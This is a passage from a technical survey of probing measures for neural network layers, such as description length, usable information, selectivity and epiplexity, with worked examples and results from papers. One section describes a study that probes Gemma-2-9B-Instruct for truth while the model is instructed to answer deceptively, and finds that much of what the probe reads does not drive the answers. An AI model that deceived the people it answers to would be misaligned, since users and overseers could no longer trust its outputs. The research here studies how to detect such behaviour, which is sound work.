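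EDL is provably non-negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. Overfitting can break this condition and make EDL negative. Surplus description length is a similar measure that subtracts the best loss the model family can achieve, whereas EDL subtracts the loss actually achieved. EDL is never larger than surplus description length, and the difference per example vanishes if training approaches the best model. The total difference may not vanish. For a regular model, it tends to about 0.72 bits per parameter, while both measures keep growing as ½ log₂ n bits per parameter.

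A further theorem relates EDL to improvement:

total fall in loss = (initial loss − average loss during training) + EDL/n

In the earlier example of an online code, the initial loss was 1 bit, the average 0.46 and the final loss 0.2. If 0.2 is also the test loss, the total fall of 0.8 bits is the sum of 0.54 (initial minus average loss) and 0.26 (average minus test loss, or EDL/n). The first term can't be negative under Donoway and colleagues' assumption, so EDL/n is a lower bound on the total improvement, although they present the result as an upper bound on improvement from training.

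Their toy models show what EDL responds to:

- **Random labels.** No rule carries over to new data, so EDL is zero on average as long as the model doesn't become overconfident.
- **Rare inputs.** A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the average loss by only πΔ.
- **Many concepts.** If a task has 100 equally common concepts, a learner needs about 519 random examples on average to see each one. EDL per example can rise as coverage nears completion.
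- **Answer format.** A model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is" and only later learn to find the answer. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer, so that learning the format doesn't hide the rest.

The paper also argues that one label can provide many bits. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" label then removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule and also takes 10 bits to encode. But a "yes" occurs only once in 1,024 times, so the label provides about 0.011 bits on average. The paper wrongly suggests that the mutual information between a label and the rule can exceed the label's entropy.

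EDL is proposed mainly as a way to distinguish eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. Elicitation should give a small total EDL, with the EDL per example falling as the dataset grows. Teaching should give a large total, with the EDL per example rising at first. A companion paper on arithmetic and reasoning, which tested Llama and Qwen models among others, reportedly supports this. Teaching a model multiplication in one notation beforehand reduced the information it needed to learn the target task by a factor of 10 to 100.

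This shows that an ability already present lowers EDL. A low EDL is good evidence that an ability was easy to add, which may be what matters for safety, but it doesn't establish that the ability was there before. A rule that is new to a model may still be easy for it to learn, and will then have a low EDL, as in elicitation. Learning the format quickly can also make EDL per example fall at the start of teaching.

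### Information for an agent with imperfect beliefs

A codelength adds up costs over a whole dataset. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead ask how much a representation helps an agent with the next label, after the agent has seen N labelled examples. Their Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R→Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | R, d_N)

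Here d_N is the data seen so far. Each H_θ is the cross-entropy of the agent's beliefs and replaces an entropy term in ordinary mutual information.

Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose a feature and a representation are independent, each with two equally likely values, but the agent initially believes they match two times out of three. Without the representation, the agent needs 1 bit per label. With it, the agent needs 1.085 bits on average, so the representation provides −0.085 bits. Averaging the costs with the agent's own beliefs instead of the true frequencies would give a gain of 0.082 bits, because the agent thinks the representation helps.

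Bayesian mutual information approaches the true mutual information as the amount of data grows, provided the agent's beliefs allow for the true distribution and meet some technical conditions. Pimentel and Cotterell also prove that the expected number of bits needed to encode a label is the sum of the label's entropy and the information the label gives about the agent's parameters. These are again the uncertainty about the feature and the uncertainty about the decoder.

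They prefer their measure to description length because a codelength grows without limit as data accumulate. This advantage is small, since dividing the codelength by the number of labels solves the same problem. However, their measure also isolates what the agent can do at a given sample size. In their experiments on labelling grammatical links, BERT and similar models provided negative information when data were scarce, while the smaller fastText vectors helped. But they approximated each agent by its single most probable setting of the weights. A true Bayesian agent averages over all plausible settings and might have overfitted less.

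### A counterexample to the data processing inequality

Bayesian mutual information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. In Pimentel and Cotterell's proof, the representation R is a count from a Poisson distribution whose mean the agent doesn't know. Processing subtracts the mean from R to give Z, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Z)).

Subtraction is reversible, so R and Z have the same mutual information with the label. But Z is more useful to an agent that is unsure of the mean, because the agent can predict from Z without knowing it. Suppose the true mean is 5 and the agent thinks that 5 and 9 are equally likely. For a count of 7, Z is 2 and the probability that the label is 1 is 0.88, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty. An agent that sees only the 7 has to average 0.88 with 0.12, the probability if the mean were 9, and gets 0.5, which leaves a full bit.

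Shannon's theorem is safe, because its ideal reader already knows the mean.

### Does the processing step smuggle in knowledge?

In a blog post, Lydia Nottingham objects that the processing function contains the true mean, which the agent lacks. More generally, Nottingham argues that people have to learn processing functions, often from far more data than they later apply them to, while these proofs treat the functions as given. Nottingham is highly uncertain about the argument and invites corrections.

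Counting bits shows that the objection is right for the Poisson example. An agent that gives the true mean a probability of 1/2 and updates its beliefs properly needs at most 1 bit more in total than an agent that knows the mean, however many labels they encode. Telling the agent which of the two means is correct also takes 1 bit, so the benefit of processing is no greater than the knowledge built into the function. This resembles the earlier inequality that counts the bits needed to describe a layer's function.

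In a probing experiment, even that benefit would mostly disappear, because the receiver has all the representations from the start and could estimate the mean from 10,000 unlabelled counts to within about 0.02.

But hidden knowledge can't explain every case. Processing can also help by stopping an agent from acting on a mistake, as with the agent that wrongly believes a feature and a representation tend to match. If we replace the representation with a constant, this agent falls back on its correct belief that both labels are equally likely, and the information rises from −0.085 bits to zero. A constant function contains no facts about the data. Choosing whether to keep or discard the representation takes one bit of knowledge, but discarding it would save 85 bits over 1,000 labels if the agent never revised its beliefs.

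Nottingham raises a similar objection to an example about encryption, in which decrypting a text makes its label easier to predict. Nottingham points out that a computer trying every key needs some information about the language to identify the right output. This is true of many ciphers. But if a public-key system always encrypts the same text in the same way, the computer can encrypt each guess and compare the result with the original ciphertext. It then needs no information about the language, so decryption provides computation but no new facts.

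For trained networks, whether the objection applies depends on what we want to know. A layer of BERT is the product of training on a huge amount of text, and any account of what it took to make a feature readable should include that training. But a probing study takes the trained network as given and compares its layers. The knowledge stored in the weights is part of what the study is trying to detect, so it makes sense to exclude it from the description length.

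## Measures that fix the reader in advance

Most probing studies measure how well one kind of probe predicts new labels after training. They don't report mutual information or a codelength, and their measure leaves out how hard it was to find the decoder.

### What accuracy and loss estimate

Probe accuracy is the share of new examples for which the probe assigns the highest probability to the correct label. It needs a baseline, because a probe that predicts "no lion" for all hundred pictures is right 75 percent of the time. It also doesn't measure confidence, which is why three very different readers of those pictures all scored 90 percent.

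Probe loss, the average cross-entropy on new examples, does take account of confidence. We can split it into three parts:

expected loss = H(Y|R) + family gap + training gap

The family gap is the extra loss of the best probe of the chosen kind compared with an ideal reader. The training gap is the extra loss of the trained probe compared with that best probe. Suppose a yes-or-no feature has an entropy of 1 bit. An ideal reader of the layer would need 0.2 bits per label, the best linear probe would need 0.5, and the trained probe needs 0.6. The layer holds 0.8 bits about the feature, a linear probe could extract 0.5 of them, and the trained probe extracts 0.4. Much of the disagreement about probing is over which of these numbers a study should aim to measure.

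For two labels, a linear probe's prediction depends on a single weighted sum of the activations, so its loss measures only linear readability, which is how well the labels separate along one direction. For example, an activation that is always 2 when the label is "yes", and is 1 or 3, equally often, when the label is "no", identifies the label perfectly. But if half the labels are "yes", the best linear probe gives both labels a probability of 1/2, because the two "no" values lie on opposite sides of the "yes" value and pull the weight in opposite directions.

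Alain and Bengio had a good reason to use linear probes. A classifier's last layer is itself a linear function followed by a softmax, so the earlier layers have to make the classes linearly separable by the end. This reason is weaker for a feature that the network never outputs, or for a layer that feeds into a nonlinear one.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe may score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, with common tags drawn more often, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

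Hewitt and Liang tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model with two layers that use context. The figures are percentages, except selectivity, which is in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
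| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one. Dropout at a rate of 0.4, then the most popular way of restraining probes, slightly lowered this probe's selectivity, to 4.1. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 percent and a simpler one scored 89.0. But the probe with the hidden layer scored even higher on the random version of that task, at 93.0 percent.

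Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it to predict the tag.

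That suggestion exposes a weakness in the measure. If word identity is easier to read from some layers than from others, accuracy on the control task depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found this problem with a probe that prompts the language model. The probe got 74.48 percent of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone.

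A representation that identifies the word holds all the information about its random tag, but the control task has no short rule for getting from the word to the tag. With 10,000 words and 45 equally likely tags, the lookup table takes about 55,000 bits to write down. Selectivity therefore compares a feature that may have a short rule with one that certainly has a long rule, and shows how easily the probe learns the long one. It is a rough substitute for measuring the length of the rule directly. Voita and Titov argue that probes scored by description length don't need the tuning that selectivity requires.

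Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those states. All 50 probes in the main results had a higher area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

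### The case for the largest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reached the opposite conclusion about probe size. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information I(Y;R). H(Y) minus a probe's expected loss is a lower bound on I(Y;R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. In the example above, our linear probe gives a bound of 0.4 bits, while a larger probe with a loss of 0.25 bits would give 0.75, much closer to the true 0.8. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, because the two are the same.

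They also object to control tasks. Real tagging is hard because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a control task removes that ambiguity. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the most common tag for any unfamiliar word. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, even though remembering words is a large part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best, to get the tightest bounds possible. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, whose word vectors don't depend on the sentence, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's estimate was higher in only five of the eleven. In English, it was higher than fastText's by 0.16 bits, compared with a label entropy of 3.61 bits. For the labels of grammatical links, BERT's estimate was higher in every language, but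 by at most 12 percent of the entropy.

In Turkish, BERT's estimated information about parts of speech was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT, because an ideal reader could work out the word from BERT's vector and then look up its fastText vector. Even the best of 50 large probes therefore underestimated BERT's information by more than the effect under study. In practice, using the largest probe does not make the estimate independent of the reader.

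The same paper also proves that if BERT gives every word in every sentence its own distinct vector, the vectors for a sentence hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal something about English or Turkish, but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but did not attempt one.

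The two sides measure different things. Pimentel and colleagues estimate how much information a layer holds, and a bigger probe is better for that. Hewitt and Liang want to know how much of a probe's success reflects the way the layer arranges the information. Only this second quantity can distinguish two layers that hold the same information, though selectivity is an imprecise measure of it. Their remedies differ less than their arguments do. Pimentel and colleagues also use a control, which replaces the representation instead of the labels, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as they are random.

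### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the restriction on the reader into part of the definition. They start with a predictive family V, the set of functions that the reader may use. Each function f takes a representation r, or no representation (written ∅), and returns a probability for every label. The definitions are

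H_V(Y|R) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[r](y) ]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[∅](y) ]

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

Here "inf" means the lowest value the family can reach or approach. Usable information, also called V-information, is the resulting fall in uncertainty. It accounts for the family gap in our loss formula but not the training gap, so the layer in the example has 0.5 bits of usable information for linear probes.

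The family must also satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some function in V makes a particular prediction for a representation, V must also contain a function that makes the same prediction for every input. Linear probes meet the condition because a probe with zero weights predicts from its constant terms alone. The condition guarantees that usable information is never negative, whereas Bayesian mutual information can be.

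Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every function, and zero if V contains only functions that ignore the representation. Suppose the reader predicts a numerical feature with a normal distribution centred on a linear function of the representation, with the fixed spread that Xu and colleagues choose. Usable information in nats is then the feature's variance times R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains.

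That last case shows that usable information can exceed mutual information. Suppose the feature is 0 or 20 with equal probability, and the representation is the same number. The mutual information is 1 bit. The variance is 100, so the usable information is 100 nats, or about 144 bits. Without the representation, this reader can do no better than a narrow distribution around 10, which is far from both values. Probes that predict classes avoid the problem if they can predict the true label frequencies without the representation. H_V(Y) then equals H(Y), and usable information cannot exceed I(Y;R).

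Xu and colleagues use RSA, a public-key encryption method, to show how their measure differs from Shannon's. Encrypting a message does not change its mutual information with its topic. But if V is a class of language-processing functions, the encrypted message contains almost no usable information about the topic, and decryption increases it.

### When usable information rises with depth

As with practical codelengths, and for the same reason, usable information can rise from one layer to the next only if applying the layer's function and then some reader in the family gives a function outside the family. A linear function of a linear function is still linear, so a linear layer cannot increase the information usable by linear probes.

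For the activation with values 1, 2 and 3, suppose the next layer uses ReLUs to compute the distance from 2. The result is 0 for every "yes" and 1 for every "no". A linear probe can now approach a loss of zero by increasing its weight, so the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For many families, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N examples. But the bound is loose. If the log-probabilities stay between −10 and 10 nats, one term of the bound allows an error of about 0.7 bits with 10,000 examples, at 90 percent confidence.

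The definition of usable information doesn't depend on how much data the reader needs. Adding units of pure noise usually lengthens the online code but doesn't change usable information, because the best linear probe gives those units zero weight.

### Conditioning on a baseline

Researchers often compare a layer with a baseline, such as the word vectors that enter the network before context is added. The usual method subtracts the baseline's score from the layer's. Suppose a tag consists of two independent yes-or-no facts, one encoded in the word vector and the other in the layer. Each score is 1 bit, so the difference is zero, even though the layer contains information that the word vector lacks.

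Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, let the probe see both. They train one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B joined to the representation R, and subtract the losses. This estimates

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

In the example, the joint probe extracts 2 bits and the baseline probe 1, so the layer gets credit for 1 bit.

Conditional probing helps explain the difference between ELMo's layers. With simple subtraction, the first layer added 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, they added 0.22 and 0.20. So half of the second layer's disadvantage came from losing information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors also stayed readable in much deeper layers than subtraction suggested. Conditioning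 changed nothing for the names of people and places or for the tone of a sentence.

Conditional information also includes whatever can be learned only from the two vectors together. If a label is "yes" exactly when one unit in B differs from one unit in R, each vector may be useless alone, but a flexible enough reader still gains a full bit when R is added to B, so that bit should not be attributed to R alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adapts the method by choosing the baseline to suit the scientific question, and adds an upper reference point, which is how well the full input predicts the feature.

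Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem about BERT and conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. They treat the family V as a hypothesis about how a network stores a feature, and deliberately don't say which family is correct. This leaves a gap, because usable information has no definite value until someone chooses V.

### A reader copied from the network

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose measuring how much information a network component could extract from its input by using a probe with exactly the same design as the component. For the last layer of a classifier, this is the linear probe.

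They applied the idea to grammar. In a transformer, only the attention heads combine information from several words at once, so a head limits how the model can use the links between words. Their probe is a newly trained attention head that multiplies the words' vectors by two matrices and turns the results into a weight for each pair of words. The probability of a sentence's grammatical tree is the product of the weights along its links, divided by the sum of the corresponding products for all possible trees. A theorem about counting trees makes the sum quick to compute.

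A deep network gave an estimate of 31.2 bits for the information that the representations hold about the syntax tree of an average English sentence. The attention probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90 percent, from layer 7 of BERT. From two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, it extracted at best 27.7 and 25.5 bits. A more restricted probe, which used the same matrix twice, recovered 23 bits from its best layer. The result for an untrained network was much lower, so training had made the trees readable to this kind of component.

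Pimentel and colleagues then examined BERT's trained attention heads. None produced attention weights that closely resembled the trees. BERT may spread the information over several heads, or it may not use it in this form. A reader modeled on a component gives an upper limit on the information that component uses. This limit is more relevant than one from an arbitrary probe, but the component may use far less.

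### Epiplexity

All these measures restrict the reader and then count the uncertainty that remains. Finzi and colleagues proposed in 2026 to measure the structure that a restricted reader learns. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Applied to a list of labels Y and their representations R, the definition starts from the best program that can run within T steps:

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[ −log₂ P(Y|R) ]

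Here |P| is the program's length in bits. Epiplexity, S_T(Y|R) = |P*|, is the length of the best program, P*. Time-bounded entropy, H_T(Y|R), is the expected number of further bits needed to encode the labels with P*. These two quantities are the model and data parts of a two-part code with a time limit.

An experiment with cellular automata shows how epiplexity and time-bounded entropy can vary separately. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update at once. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The starting row determines the final row, so the conditional Shannon entropy is zero for every rule. The model soon learned the simple pattern that rule 15 produces, and epiplexity and time-bounded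 entropy were both low. Under rule 30 the model made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity low. Under rule 54 it improved slowly and steadily, which gave high epiplexity and moderate time-bounded entropy.

The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, as in the online code. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method called requential coding, which trains a student network on examples sampled from a teacher network. The sender needs only enough bits to correct the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the code leaves out most of the randomness in the examples. Requential coding gives an explicit description of the student with a known running time, but takes two to ten times as long as the simpler method. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, though the two methods usually rank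 datasets similarly.

Usable information does not count the length of the decoder, and it limits only the computation the reader uses to make predictions, not the search for the best reader. In the practical estimates of epiplexity, the time limit also covers training, because the code describes a network by the training run that produces it, and the receiver has to repeat that run. Epiplexity differs from ordinary description length in having a time limit and in how the result is used. Normally the data are given and we look for the model with the shortest total description length. Finzi and colleagues fix the amount of computation and compare datasets, looking for high epiplexity because a network trained on such data may learn structure that it can reuse. In their measurements, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs, whose information was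 over 99 percent random.

Epiplexity, S_T, is hard to interpret alone when comparing layers. The best program is very short if a single unit gives the label, but it is also very short if the layer has nothing to do with the labels, because it then only specifies the label frequencies. Only the time-bounded entropy, H_T, distinguishes the perfect layer from the useless one. The sum S_T + H_T, which is a description length with a time limit, would be a reasonable score for a layer.

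### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it holds fixed | What it counts as a cost | Can a deeper layer score better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | The kind of probe, its training and the dataset | Wrong answers, however confident | Yes, if the labels become easier for that probe to separate |
| Selectivity | The same, plus a control task | Wrong answers, and success on random labels | Yes, even when accuracy falls, as in ELMo |
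| Usable information | The family of readers | Uncertainty that remains for the family's best reader | Yes, if the layer computes something that the family cannot |
| Description length | The code and the number of labels | Remaining uncertainty, plus describing or learning the decoder | Yes, if the remaining rule is shorter or easier to learn (a lower number is better) |

As the number of labels grows without limit, the online codelength per label approaches H_V(Y|R), provided the probe family is fixed and training finds its best probe. Usable information and description length then rank the layers in the same order. The rankings can differ when labels are limited, because a probe on one layer may need many more examples than a probe on another to reach the same final loss.

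### Whether the network uses the feature

None of these measures involves the rest of the network. A later layer might not use a feature that every probe can decode. *Before the Choice* (2026) recounts a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can be highly accurate on properties a model doesn't need for its task. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

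In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of 16,384. They ranked the list's directions by how closely each one matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in it. Only 22 directions were in the top 200 of both rankings.

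They then removed sets of directions from layer 20 while the model was running. Removing directions that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. The gap was smaller when they chose the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other half. Directions that ranked high on both lists then changed 12.2 percent of answers, those that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5 percent, and random ones again changed 1 percent.

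The large effect of the shared directions is unsurprising because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The weak effect of the others is more informative, because it shows that much of what a successful probe reads can have little influence on the output. In a check on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", so the removal mostly pushed the model towards one answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model was using a representation of truth.

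Such experiments can also fail to remove the feature. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), Jiang gives an example in which a layer stores the same label in two units and the probe reads only one. Deleting that unit disables the probe, but a new probe can read the other. Jiang also tested small sequence models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After the usual intervention, which deletes the one direction a probe found, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. The size of the drop in the model's performance therefore doesn't show whether the model needed the feature.

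Jiang's remedy is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then compare the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. On two pretrained models, the full deletion reduced relative accuracy by 71 and 89 percent, while random deletions reduced it by less than 3 percent. A nonlinear form of the feature could still remain after the procedure. In every pretrained model Jiang studied, the layer where a probe read the feature best was different from the layer where deleting the feature did the most damage.

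## How the amount of data changes the ranking of layers

The ranking of two layers by description length can reverse when a researcher uses 10,000 labels instead of 1,000, even with the same network, feature and probe. Whitney and colleagues explain this with the loss-data curve.

### Heights and areas on one curve

Probe loss is the height of the curve at a chosen sample size n. Description length, measured with the online code, is the area under the curve from zero to n. Mutual information corresponds to the height the curve approaches as n grows without limit, which is H(Y|R), provided the probe can represent the true probabilities and training finds them.

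Two layers' curves cross if one falls earlier but levels off higher than the other. The three measures can then rank the layers differently, and two of the rankings can change as n grows.

### A crossing at 4,000 labels

Suppose a yes-or-no feature has two equally common labels, and describing n labels takes 200 + 0.3n bits with layer A and 1,000 + 0.1n bits with layer B. B's decoder takes five times as many bits to learn as A's, but it leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty per label instead of 0.3.

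| Labels | Layer A (bits) | Layer B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,200 | 11,000 |

B's decoder takes 800 more bits to learn than A's but saves 0.2 bits on every label, so B gives a shorter description than A only when there are more than 800/0.2 = 4,000 labels.

The loss curves cross much earlier. Suppose each probe guesses at first, at one bit per label, and then learns its rule all at once. The totals in the table then imply that the probe on A learns its rule after about 286 labels and the probe on B after about 1,111. With fewer than 286 labels, the layers tie at one bit per label. From about 1,111 to 4,000 labels, B has the lower probe loss but A has the shorter description length.

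Both answers are correct. With 2,000 labels, layer B gives the best classifier for future examples, but layer A gives the shortest description of those labels, because the probe on B is only guessing for more than half of them. If the final losses are the lowest any probe could reach, layer B has more mutual information with the labels at every sample size, 0.9 bits to 0.7.

Whitney and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the feature is the parity of an unknown subset of d input bits. One representation is the input itself, which resembles an early layer that has lost no information. The other is a single bit that equals the label apart from random errors, much like a late layer that has computed the answer imperfectly. With d = 1,000 and an error rate of 10 percent, the noisy bit is useful almost immediately but always leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty per label. The input is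 useless at first, but as in the earlier parity example, slightly more than 1,000 labels are enough to identify the subset, and the learner then makes no mistakes. Identifying the subset adds about 1,000 bits to an ideal learner's description length, so the noisy bit gives the shorter description up to about 2,130 labels, and the input does after that.

### Fixing the loss instead of the sample size

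Whitney and colleagues object that probe loss and description length always produce a ranking, even when there are too few labels for any representation to solve the task. They propose to choose a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task is solved well enough, and to measure what it takes to get there. If L(i) is the probe's expected loss after training on i labels, their two measures are

ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

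surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

Sample complexity is the point where the curve reaches a horizontal line at height ε. Surplus description length (SDL) is the area between the curve and that line. Once the loss stays below ε, more labels change neither quantity.

For layers A and B, with the sudden learning described above, the surplus is as follows.

| Tolerance (bits per label) | Layer A | Layer B |
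|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 171 bits | 667 bits |
| 0.2 | infinite | 889 bits |
| 0.05 | infinite | infinite |

The ranking no longer depends on the size of the evaluation set, but it does depend on the tolerance. A is better if a loss of 0.4 is good enough, and B is better if the loss has to be 0.2.

The tolerance ε also has to be higher than the lowest loss the probe can reach. Whitney and colleagues first define SDL with the true entropy H(Y|X) in place of ε and describe the result as bounded, but it can be infinite. If a layer has lost even a hundredth of a bit about the feature, every label adds at least that much to the surplus. The surplus can also be infinite for a layer that has lost nothing, because the excess loss of a well-behaved model falls only as 1/i, and the sum of 1/i grows without limit.

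Setting a margin above the lowest loss makes the sum finite, but the sum then depends on the margin chosen. By the standard formula, a probe with 1,000 parameters comes within 0.1 bits of its best loss after about 7,200 labels. Halving the margin to 0.05 bits doubles the number of labels needed and adds about 500 bits to the surplus.

### Digits and parts of speech

In their first experiment, Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of MNIST digits: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the eight-number code of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and regenerate images. The probes had two hidden layers of 512 units, and the results are averages over eight random seeds. The tolerance was 0.1, probably in nats, though the paper doesn't state the units.

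| Labels | Measure | CIFAR-10 network | Pixels | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Probe loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Description length | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| 60 | SDL | over 117 | over 141 | over 88 |
| 31,936 | Probe loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Description length | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| 31,936 | SDL | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| 31,936 | Sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

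The VAE's short code was the best representation by both probe loss and description length with 60 labels, and the CIFAR-10 network was the best by both with 31,936. With the larger number of labels, the VAE still had a slightly shorter description length than the pixels, although the pixels had a lower loss. The two measures disagreed in the same way about layers A and B at 2,000 labels.

At 60 labels, every SDL figure is only a lower bound, because no probe has reached the tolerance. Ranking the representations by these bounds would be premature, which is the mistake SDL is meant to prevent. Even at 31,936 labels, SDL doesn't settle the order of the pixels and the VAE. The VAE's surplus is still growing by about 0.03 per label, and at that rate it would overtake the pixels' surplus after roughly 4,400 more labels. If the loss fell quickly to 0.1, the VAE might finish with the smaller surplus.

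The second experiment used ELMo's layers to predict parts of speech, with four random seeds. Layer 0 contains word vectors that don't depend on the sentence, and layers 1 and 2 add context.

| Labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Probe loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Description length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Probe loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
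| 474,838 | Description length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | SDL | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| 474,838 | Sample complexity | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 had the shortest description with 461 labels and by far the longest with 474,838. This is good evidence that the reversal happens between layers of a real network, not just in constructed examples.

The surplus description length (SDL) figures for ELMo are less reliable. By definition, SDL can't be smaller than the description length minus 0.1 per label, which is about 5,165 for layer 1, but the paper reports 2,765. The reported description lengths and SDLs therefore can't come from the same curve in the same units. The sample complexities are also coarse, since each is the first tested size at which the loss was below 0.1.

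### The price of a tolerance

For practical applications, Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε from the design requirements. Sample complexity can be defined with accuracy as well as with loss. For example, if an object detector needs to be right on only 80 percent of frames and labels are expensive, the best representation is the one that reaches 80 percent accuracy with the fewest labels. For research benchmarks, they suggest training a large model on the raw inputs of the full dataset and using its validation loss as ε. In a blog post about the paper, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) recommend adding a small margin for estimation error.

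Choosing ε with the benchmark method makes SDL depend on the sample size again. A large model trained on ten times as much data would usually have a lower loss, which would make the tolerance stricter and might change the ranking. Anyone who uses SDL should therefore say how much data they used to choose ε.

A layer may also never reach the tolerance, either because it has lost information about the feature or because the probe can't use the information it has. ELMo's layer 0 was still at 0.17 after 474,838 labels, and some uncertainty would remain with any number of labels because its vectors don't depend on the rest of the sentence. In such cases an experiment can only give a lower bound, which doesn't distinguish a layer that needs more labels from one that will never reach the tolerance. And if the true value is infinite, SDL treats a layer that narrowly misses the tolerance the same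 as a useless one.

Donoway and colleagues criticise SDL for requiring effectively unlimited data and knowledge of the best achievable loss, which their excess description length does not require. Their objection applies to SDL measured from the best loss. If researchers instead choose a tolerance ε, they don't need to know the best loss, and they need only enough data to reach ε.

Estimating SDL with guaranteed accuracy still takes a lot of data. The theorem in Whitney and colleagues assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as labels are added. Even with 100 independent datasets of about 1,000 labels each, it guarantees only that the error is at most about 223, with 90 percent confidence, when the whole area is at most 1,000. In their experiments, Whitney and colleagues drew overlapping samples from a single dataset, which needs much less data but has no such guarantee.

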